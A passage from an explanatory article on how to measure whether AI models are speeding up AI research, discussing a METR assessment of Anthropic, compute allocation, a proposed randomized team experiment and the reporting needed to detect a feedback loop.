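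That revenue also pays for chips and researchers. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but most research chips are used for work other than training. The team had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Anthropic has since included the allocation of computing power among the measurements it wants laboratories to publish, and it calls computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

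A company could isolate AI's contribution more cleanly with an experiment. It could randomly assign research projects to teams with its newest model or teams with last year's, give both equal staff and chips, and compare what they achieve after a few months. This would be a small version of Yudkowsky's push test. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the benefit per point of capability is rising towards the level that acceleration requires. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, so it could run a crude version by comparing the same teams before and after they get the model. Two weeks is too short to see whether the teams build better models, but it might be long enough to count the experiments they complete.

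To measure the whole loop, a company would have to report its number of staff, the number of chips it uses for research, the scores of its internal models, and how much computing power its current algorithms need to match an older model, all for the same dates. It would also have to report how long each round of improvement takes. The clearest evidence of feedback would come from a period when growth in staff and chips slowed but the algorithms kept improving faster and faster.
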